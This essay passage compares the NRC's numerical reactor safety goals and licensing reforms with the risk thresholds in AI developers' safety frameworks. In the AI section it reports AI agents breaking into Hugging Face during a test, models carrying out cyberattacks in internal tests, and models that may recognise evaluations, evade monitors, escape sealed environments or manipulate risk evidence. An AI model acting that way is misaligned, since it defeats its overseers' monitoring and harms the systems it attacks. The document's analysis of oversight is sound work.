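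By 1997 the staff had settled on two surrogates for the limits on deaths. A plant should have no more than one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and no more than one large early release in 100,000. The staff chose the second figure because existing risk assessments suggested that a plant at that level would just meet the objective for prompt deaths.

Dividing each health objective by the matching surrogate gives the chance of death per accident at which the two limits coincide.

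| Accident | Surrogate limit per reactor-year | Health objective | Implied chance of death per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Prompt death, 5 in 10 million a year | 1 in 20 for the average person within a mile |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Cancer death, 2 in 1 million a year | 1 in 50 for the average person within ten miles |

If 1,000 people live within a mile, the first row corresponds to 50 prompt deaths per large early release. If 100,000 people live within ten miles, the second corresponds to 2,000 cancer deaths per core damage accident. Three Mile Island damaged half a core but caused nowhere near 2,000 cancer deaths, because the containment held.

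Most core damage accidents would probably kill far fewer people than the table allows, so the core damage limit is much stricter than the health objectives require. The ACRS pointed out in 1996 that a limit derived from the health objectives alone could exceed one in 1,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a core damage accident about once every ten years. Few people would accept that, even if none of the accidents harmed anyone off site.

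The committee therefore wanted the commissioners to make one in 10,000 a fundamental goal in its own right. In a 1997 memorandum, NRC chairman Shirley Jackson gave the arguments for and against. The staff already treated the figure as a fundamental goal in practice, and it expressed the principle of defence in depth. But several plants' own calculations showed that they did not meet it, and it was hard to justify in terms of harm to society. The commissioners never adopted it as a fundamental goal.

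The annual limits also leave out short periods of high risk. The ACRS gave the example of a plant that spends one day at a core damage frequency of one in 100 per reactor-year, perhaps because several systems are out of service for maintenance. That day adds about 2.7 in 100,000 to the year's risk, more than a quarter of the annual limit.

### Screening safety upgrades

A backfit is a change that the NRC orders at a plant it has already licensed. If adequate protection does not require the change, the NRC can impose it only when it would substantially increase safety and the improvement justifies the cost. The commissioners did not say how large a "substantial" increase had to be. Under the NRC's 1995 guidelines, staff normally decide whether an increase is substantial by comparing the proposed change with the safety goals.

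NRC staff consider a reduction in core damage frequency clearly substantial if it is at least one in 10,000 per reactor-year. A plant with an estimated frequency of one in 20,000 could not achieve that reduction even if an upgrade prevented every core damage accident. A smaller reduction can still justify a backfit, and staff give more weight to cases where the containment would fail early in more than a tenth of core damage accidents. But an upgrade can show less of a reduction at a plant with a lower estimated frequency, which makes it harder for the NRC to require one.

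This is a sensible way to direct money to the plants where it will prevent the most harm. But if analysts leave a hazard such as fire out of the risk estimate, a better fire barrier will seem to prevent no harm and may be rejected. The 1995 guidelines partly allow for this by asking staff to include hazards from outside the plant where they have the information, and to add qualitative judgement where the estimates are very uncertain.

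### Regulatory Guide 1.174

Plant owners can use the same figures to ask for fewer requirements. An owner who wants to test a pump less often, or keep running while a generator is under repair, needs the NRC to change the plant's licence terms. The NRC staff proposed a method for judging such requests in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (1997) and issued it the following year as Regulatory Guide 1.174.

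The ACRS had agreed with the staff and the industry that some increases in risk should be permissible. It suggested sorting requests into three regions according to the size of the increase and the plant's existing risk. The final guide uses these figures for core damage:

| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Considers it, unless the plant's total appears to be well above 1 in 10,000 |
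| Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The figures for large early releases are all ten times lower. The owner must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins, comply with the regulations, and monitor the results of the change.

If each of 100 reactors raised its core damage frequency by one in a million per year, the fleet would have one extra accident every 10,000 years. That is a small added risk in exchange for dropping a useless test. A reactor's total core damage frequency is harder to estimate than the change. In 1979 the commissioners told staff to prefer relative comparisons, because errors often cancel. An owner who wants an increase in the middle row must also show the total, and any hazard missing from the assessment makes that total look lower than it is.

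### Doubts about the risk assessments

When the commissioners decided in 1990 not to make the numbers binding, they also reported that a sample of plants had done better than the health objectives, which they said might or might not mean that the regulations were too strict. Jackson's remark that several plants missed the core damage figure is consistent with the 1990 finding, because the health objectives are easier to meet.

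The evidence came from risk assessments that Nourbakhsh describes as varying in quality. In 1988 the NRC asked every owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, but it did not require a probabilistic risk assessment. By 1995 most owners had done one anyway.

David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists made the fullest case against relying on plant risk assessments in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000). He argued that analysts assumed plants had no design faults and followed every safety requirement, although owners reported hundreds of design problems each year. The analysts also ignored ageing and treated the reactor vessel as unbreakable. Because the NRC had set no minimum standard for the assessments, owners of nearly identical plants reported very different accident probabilities. Lochbaum objected most strongly to using these results to cut back tests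 and inspections.

Engineering societies have since written standards for risk assessments, which address part of his complaint. His objection about omitted faults is harder to answer, and events at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio soon illustrated it. In late 2001 the NRC's staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks around the openings in the reactor vessel's lid. The owner asked for more time, partly because of a risk estimate, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002.

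In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the high-pressure water. Congress's auditors reported in 2004 that the NRC's risk estimate had been flawed and too low. Even so, the estimate had exceeded the levels that the NRC generally accepted under its numerical guideline, which supported a shutdown, but officials had decided against one.

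### Predicted and observed accidents

By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Cores had melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986, and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. The Fukushima reactors shut down after an earthquake, but a tsunami higher than the plant's defences then flooded the backup power supplies, a common-cause failure on the scale of a whole site. Rasmussen's team had concluded in 1975 that floods added little to the risk.

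The observed rate depends on what one counts.

| What is counted, to 2011 | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors with melted cores | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Reactors that melted and released large amounts of radioactivity | 4 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Accidents with melted cores, one per site | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Accidents with large releases, one per site | 2 | 1 in 7,300 |

The atmospheric scientists Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, in *Global Risk of Radioactive Fallout after Major Nuclear Reactor Accidents* (2012), counted the four reactors in the second row. They rounded the rate down to one major accident per 5,000 reactor-years, or one every ten to twenty years for some 440 reactors. That rate was 200 times the NRC's 1990 estimate for a core melt with containment failure.

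Counting Fukushima three times treats one tsunami as three independent pieces of evidence and overstates how much we have learned about how often such events happen, but a single count ignores the loss of three reactors, which matters for estimating total harm. Chernobyl is also a doubtful guide to American plants, because it was a Soviet design that could surge in power when it lost cooling water and had no Western-style containment. But risk assessments for Western plants had not prepared anyone for Fukushima, whose reactors were an American design.

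Analysts also disagree about whether the past rate still applies. Rose and Sweeting, in *How Safe Is Nuclear Power?* (2016), estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign, depending on the database, that accidents had become rarer as the industry learned from them. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) gave more weight to recent years, and by their method Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt in the following year tenfold. An estimate weighted this way also falls faster in years without a melt, and the world's reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years since 2011 without another one.

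At the American limit of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, 14,500 reactor-years would produce 1.45 accidents on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 18 percent. Three accidents are therefore more than expected but could be bad luck. If the five melted reactors were independent failures, the chance of five or more would be under 2 percent. At WASH-1400's rate of one in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents would be only about 4 percent.

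Reactors in the United States have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a core melt. That excludes, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above about one in 1,500 per reactor-year, but the record is too short to confirm that the fleet meets the limit of one in 10,000. The NRC still has to rely on calculations for rates that low, and for the even lower rates that designers claim for new plants, which Nourbakhsh puts at a tenth of the older plants' risk or less.

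### Land contamination

Nobody at Fukushima died promptly of radiation, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Such an accident counts for little under the health objectives, because a successful evacuation reduces the estimated deaths and the calculation leaves out ruined land and lost homes.

The omission was deliberate. In 1980 the ACRS discussed the loss of an aquifer or of rich farmland as a possible measure of harm but found no sound basis for a limit. In 1985 a staff group concluded that the $1,000 per person-rem the NRC used to value averted radiation doses was high enough to cover property damage outside the plant as well.

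The lack of a goal for land contamination was harder to defend after Chernobyl. The staff acknowledged in the late 1990s that contaminated land could be a major effect of an accident, and in 2000 they said that a goal for it would send a clear message. They still recommended against one because they thought the tools for predicting contamination far from a plant were too weak. Instead, they suggested a sentence saying that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. The sentence was part of a revision that the commissioners declined to issue in 2001.

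Fukushima reopened the question of how to treat the economic consequences of accidents. In August 2012 the staff offered three options: change nothing, update the guidance on costs and benefits, or explore changes that could include a policy statement on property damage modelled on the safety goals. Most ACRS members favoured exploring changes, while three preferred updating the guidance. The commissioners chose to update the guidance in March 2013, and wrote that economic consequences "should not be treated as equivalent in regulatory character" to adequate protection of health and safety.

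In practice, property damage can help to justify an upgrade, but no amount of it breaches a goal. The commissioners had some legal basis for this distinction, since the standard of adequate protection concerns health and safety. But the Atomic Energy Act also lets the NRC make rules to minimise danger to property, so the law did not prevent them from setting a goal for property damage. The weakness of the models is a better argument against a precise limit, though the commissioners had accepted large uncertainties when they set a goal for cancer deaths.

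### Part 53

The surrogates suit reactors that use ordinary water as coolant. In a molten salt reactor the fuel may already be liquid, so "core damage" has no clear meaning. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework for any kind of reactor, which became Part 53 of the NRC's regulations. Part 53 is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

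The NRC already had a method for such reactors that used the health objectives. In 2020 it endorsed industry guidance under which a designer adds up the risks from all the accidents considered and compares the totals with 5 in 10 million for prompt deaths and 2 in a million for cancer. The designer also plots each type of accident on a chart of frequency against dose, much as Farmer had proposed in 1967. The staff cautioned that the line on the chart was not a regulatory limit.

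Part 53 does not make the health objectives compulsory. In March 2024 the commissioners rejected a staff draft that would have written them into the rule. The rule sets a fixed limit of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site for accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. For other accidents, each applicant must propose a "comprehensive risk metric", a measure of the plant's overall risk, and a performance objective to compare it with. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called this requirement a departure from the NRC's earlier use of risk metrics.

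In its March replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) called the health objectives one acceptable approach and said applicants could propose others. It declined to equate any of them with adequate protection, because no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". Applicants may also replace a full probabilistic risk assessment with another systematic evaluation of risk.

Commenters criticized this arrangement for different reasons. Tom Gurdziel, a member of the public, wanted a set of numbers for acceptable risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. Another commenter predicted that most applicants would fall back on the health objectives anyway, because no company could develop a new metric and win approval for it within a single application. The commenter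 added that if applicants did propose their own metrics, the NRC might hold similar companies to different standards.

The NRC replied that its rule was clear enough and that guidance would follow. In August 2026 it published a draft of that guidance, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), and took comments until 21 September. The health objectives therefore remain in Part 53 as a default that an applicant can replace if the NRC approves. This may help a designer whose reactor fits the old measures badly, but it also lets the company seeking a licence propose the risk level the NRC will judge it against.

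### The 2025 executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. By September 2026 the NRC had proposed nearly all the rules the order called for, eight of them with comment periods in July and August, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

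The largest is a 553-page proposal of 1 July on reactor licensing. The order had asked the NRC to replace qualitative safety tests with fixed thresholds based on data and "credible, realistic risks". In response, the NRC proposed new definitions of the accidents that plants must be designed to withstand, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. How strict the definitions are will depend on who decides which risks are credible. Before 2011, many engineers would not have considered the Fukushima tsunami a credible risk.

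A second proposal would drop the ALARA principle, which makes licensees reduce radiation doses to workers and the public in normal operation below the legal limits where they reasonably can. The NRC wants to replace it with a graded approach, in which precautions increase as doses near the limits.

The order had also asked the NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits". According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC rejected a threshold below which radiation would count as safe, because the scientific evidence did not support one. It kept the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose.

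Nieh said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering standards. The Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026) reported that the industry's trade association expects doses to stay well below the limits, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) that the NRC would expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money".

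Lyman's objection follows from the NRC's own premise that every dose carries some risk, because removing the duty to go below the limit permits any dose up to it. The practical loss may still be small if the industry is right about its incentives.

In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse safety evidence from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Critics worried about different risk thresholds at those departments, and the NRC replied that applicants must still meet all its requirements, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell had told Congress in May that the NRC was losing its most experienced staff. Losing them matters more under Part 53, because reviewers may have to judge a risk metric that nobody has used before.

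On 3 November 2026 the NRC published new procedures with strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, according to The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Two weeks later it moved to narrow the work of the ACRS, the committee that drafted the first safety goals in 1980. The committee would lose its right to recommend new regulations and receive an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December 2026. The 1986 safety goals have not changed.

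### The British alternative

Britain treats a risk above one in 10,000 a year as intolerable and one below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This duty comes from general British safety law and still applies below the lower level, though inspectors then rarely press for more.

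The British intolerable level is 200 times the American objective for prompt deaths, but this ratio makes the American standard look stricter than it is. A British regulator would normally refuse to accept a plant above the intolerable level, whereas a licensed American plant may miss the objective. The British broadly acceptable level is only twice the American figure.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses British plants, also has an upper figure of one in 100,000 a year and a lower figure of one in 10 million a year for accidents that kill 100 people or more. Whether a plant meets these figures depends partly on how many people live nearby, so Commissioner Bernthal's hypothetical reactor in Central Park would have much more difficulty meeting them than the American objectives.

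## 2023–2026: what AI developers' frameworks say about acceptable risk

Under Part 53, a company that wants to build a reactor proposes a measure of the reactor's overall risk, and the NRC decides whether to accept it. A company that builds an advanced AI model usually writes the safety framework, tests the model, and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, compared their frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). The twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and smaller developers such as Cohere. Most of them monitor two to four dangers, usually chosen from cyberattacks, weapons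 of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI systems.

### How a capability threshold works

Reactor analysts start with an initial failure and estimate how often it leads to harm, whereas AI developers mostly start with a harm and ask what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much easier to cause. For example, under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, a model crosses a threshold if it could "significantly help" people with no more than an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

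Testers then look for that ability in the model. They have to try about as hard as a real attacker would, because a model that doesn't show the ability in a clumsy test may still help someone who knows how to prompt it. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are machine learning models that screen users' requests and the answers they receive. It also restricts access, pays people who find ways around its protections, and guards against theft of the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work.

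The developer never has to say how likely an attack is, with or without the safeguards. It still makes judgements about acceptable risk, starting with which scenarios to include, because a danger outside the framework triggers no tests or safeguards. Cohere left out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it thought research on their likelihood was immature. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The measurability requirement excludes dangers that nobody knows how to measure, some of which may be large. The NRC likewise left sabotage out of its safety goals because nobody knew how to measure the risk.

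The developer also sets the threshold at which a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. Below that threshold, it accepts whatever risk remains under its ordinary safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep operating without human help as a trigger for stronger protection. In October 2024 it changed the trigger to a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it first considered, did not require stronger safeguards. Anthropic may have been right, but it accepted the risk without estimating it.

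Tests are imperfect, so developers need a margin for error. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and models that might cross a threshold. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It dropped the figure because its methods could not confidently predict whether a model was that far from a threshold. Dropping it was more honest than keeping a falsely precise number, but Anthropic now has to choose a margin case by case.

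The largest judgement concerns the safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with such a weapon, and that one in 100 of those who get past the safeguards carries out an attack. Safeguards that stop 99 percent of them would let ten people through a year, leading to one attack every ten years on average. Safeguards that stop 99.9 percent would lead to one every 100 years. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Reviewers who agreed on every figure in this example could still disagree about which safeguards meet that standard.

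Capability thresholds resemble the AEC's design basis accidents. AI developers assume that someone will try to misuse a capable model, as the AEC's engineers assumed that a pipe had broken. A model can therefore pass every check even if its developer does not know how often all the safeguards will fail at once.

OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind to its Astra model, concluding in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At this level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. Outsiders can test whether Astra has this ability, but the threshold includes neither the probability of a disastrous attack nor the probability at which OpenAI would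 withhold the model.

### "Below acceptable levels"

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The summary of the 2024 version described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels", and the summary of the 2025 version repeated the sentence. The wording implies that Anthropic had a risk tolerance but does not specify it. The AEC had been equally vague in 1956 when it referred to an "acceptable minimum" probability of accidents.

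Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and withdrew the promise. It said the previous version had committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to doing unilaterally.

| Version | Promise about the level of risk | How Anthropic judges a model |
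|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Keep risks below acceptable levels | Tests chosen in advance, with a sixfold buffer |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | A case that the model is far enough from each threshold |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same | The same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to reach an acceptable level regardless of competitors | Regular Risk Reports that weigh risks against benefits |
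| 3.4, July 2026 | The same | The same, with a revised threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast development goes, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

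This is a serious argument against promising to stop at a limit, but a much weaker one against stating the limit. The NRC published its safety goals in 1986 while allowing plants that missed them to keep running. Anthropic could state what level of risk it considers acceptable and explain its decision whenever it goes ahead despite a higher risk. It does part of this in its current policy, where it promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses "significant risks in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. The policy does not define how large a risk has to be to count as significant.

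Developers call the risk that a model adds to what already exists its marginal risk. If five companies offer models that would help an attacker equally and one company withdraws its model, the attacker can use any of the other four. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though the five models together may have made an attack far more likely. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lead them all to weaken their standards.

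The NRC's health objectives also use a baseline, but it counts only other causes of death, so a more dangerous reactor industry would not loosen the limit. If an AI company instead compares itself with its competitors, each new dangerous model raises the baseline for the next one.

Anthropic sets conditions on using marginal risk to justify going ahead. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors, the benefits it expects, and its efforts to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the decision. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

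Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic says it fears, in which several companies race with weak safeguards, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

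According to Zvi's late-2026 blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one of Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic was that the rewrite gave up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not provide enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. His examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, but outsiders cannot tell from them how much risk would make it do so again.

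### Numbers that do not limit risk

The frameworks contain many figures, and some are easy to mistake for risk tolerances. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most elaborate. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Anthropic also considers it met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or if it expects the pace to double, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and seems likely to speed up progress further.

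Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If developers used three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms became three times as efficient, the combined gain would be ninefold. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain, which would take only one year at double the pace. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

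In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Four months later, as it prepared to list its shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. On 2 November it warned investors in its prospectus that it might meet the threshold imminently, and on 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model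 and the other the direction of the company's research.

Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* likewise describes the announcement as a reassessment of the risks of future models, not necessarily a response to a new discovery. Investors learned that Anthropic expects the pace of progress to double. They could not tell from the threshold alone how much this raises the chance of a catastrophe, because the threshold measures speed. If a Risk Report covers a model that meets the threshold and its public version omits important information, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of the report, but meeting the threshold does not automatically require a pause.

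On 30 November, Amodei paused the general release of Anthropic's new frontier models and moved the early training of the next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called the six-week delay proactive and said it was not due to a safety or security risk. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. A developer can evidently be cautious without a numerical limit on risk, but outsiders cannot tell from these steps what level of risk would justify a longer pause.

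xAI has published figures that look more like limits. In its framework of August 2025, it aimed to keep its models from answering more than one in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous information. It also aimed for a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure.

If users sent 100,000 restricted queries like those in the test, a model just under the first limit would answer almost 5,000 of them. The harm would depend on who was asking, whether the answers gave them anything they could not find elsewhere, and what other obstacles they faced. In the terms of the Reactor Safety Study, xAI set a maximum failure rate for one safety system but did not place it in an event tree. The benchmark limit is even less like a risk tolerance, because nobody knows what chance of catastrophe corresponds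 to a dishonesty rate of 49 percent.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit at the end of November 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman suggested shared industry limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models operate.

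Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that developers already calculate. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI published came from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Even a reliable measure of this sort would measure only a model's capability, and someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept at that level. OpenAI says society should decide how far AI should surpass people, but it did not say how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

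### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies the severity of the harm it covers but not an acceptable probability. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of such harm. American aviation rules do set a probability limit, of once in a billion flight-hours.

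Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Stelling and colleagues credit DeepMind as the only developer to cover all four main dangers, but criticise the framework's discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A reader cannot tell how much a risk must increase to count as heightened, or who could object if DeepMind judged an update unnecessary.

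OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In July, during a security test, its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. To compare costs and benefits as the NRC does, OpenAI would also need to estimate the harm that the monitoring prevents.

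OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the company's new procedures, which use safety cases. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

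OpenAI's procedure lets the people who apply it decide what "sufficient" means, much as Congress let the AEC decide what "adequate protection" meant. Unlike the AEC, which did not build the reactors it licensed, OpenAI's reviewers are judging their own company's product.

OpenAI also relies on defence in depth. It trains models in sealed computer environments without live internet access, monitors their behaviour, and trains them to behave as intended. After the Hugging Face attack, it concluded that it should not rely on the sealed environment alone.

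These layers can fail from a common cause, as reactor safeguards can. A model skilled enough to escape the sealed environment may also be better at hiding its actions from the monitors. OpenAI's monitors work best on models that state their intentions in their written reasoning, and the company now tests how reliably its models do so. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sealed environment. These tests can expose weaknesses in each layer and could eventually supply some of the failure rates needed for a calculation.

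### From "very low" to "low"

Developers usually use words rather than numbers to describe the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic publishes its judgements in system cards, which accompany new models, and in Risk Reports every three to six months. It used "very low" in its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5 and "low" in its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also raised from "very low" to "low" its rating of the risk that AI models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests.

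Anthropic therefore gave a reason for the change, but readers cannot tell from the two ratings whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Nor can they tell how close a "low" risk is to one that Anthropic would refuse to accept. For a reactor, by contrast, they can compare an estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years with a limit of one in 10,000. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but the main claims in the August report are in words.

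Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims. One is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the latter with four lines of evidence. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on two arguments about training.

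Several modest pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose that, based on experience with earlier models, a new model has a 10 percent chance of hidden misalignment, and that the tests pass every well-behaved model but also pass one in ten misaligned models. A model that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of being misaligned. But if misaligned models often recognise the tests and behave well during them, the tests might pass nine in ten of them, and a model that passes would still have about a 9 percent chance of being misaligned.

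These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is real. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If similar tests made earlier models look safe, the same weakness could have affected Anthropic's experience with those models, which would be a common-cause failure in the evidence. Because Anthropic used only words, readers cannot tell how much it allowed for this when it moved from "unlikely" to "very unlikely".

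Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic's threat modelling is "sufficient". The members of the Lewis review faced the same question about WASH-1400 and could not agree on an answer. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, and included that review. This may catch mistakes, but Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the work behind a risk assessment, the people writing it must consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

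According to Zvi, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, questioned the method in Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. The reviewers of WASH-1400 had reached nearly the opposite result, approving of the method but distrusting the total. An outsider's agreement makes a conclusion more credible, but two parties who both call a risk "low" may still disagree about its size.

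### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria from an earlier proposal for AI risk management, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk mitigation and governance. A framework scores zero on a criterion it never mentions and 100 percent if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company may consider something.

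Researchers scored each framework, and two other researchers checked the results for consistency. The process produced over 100,000 words of explanation. The table gives some of the scores.

| Developer | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% |
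| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 20% |
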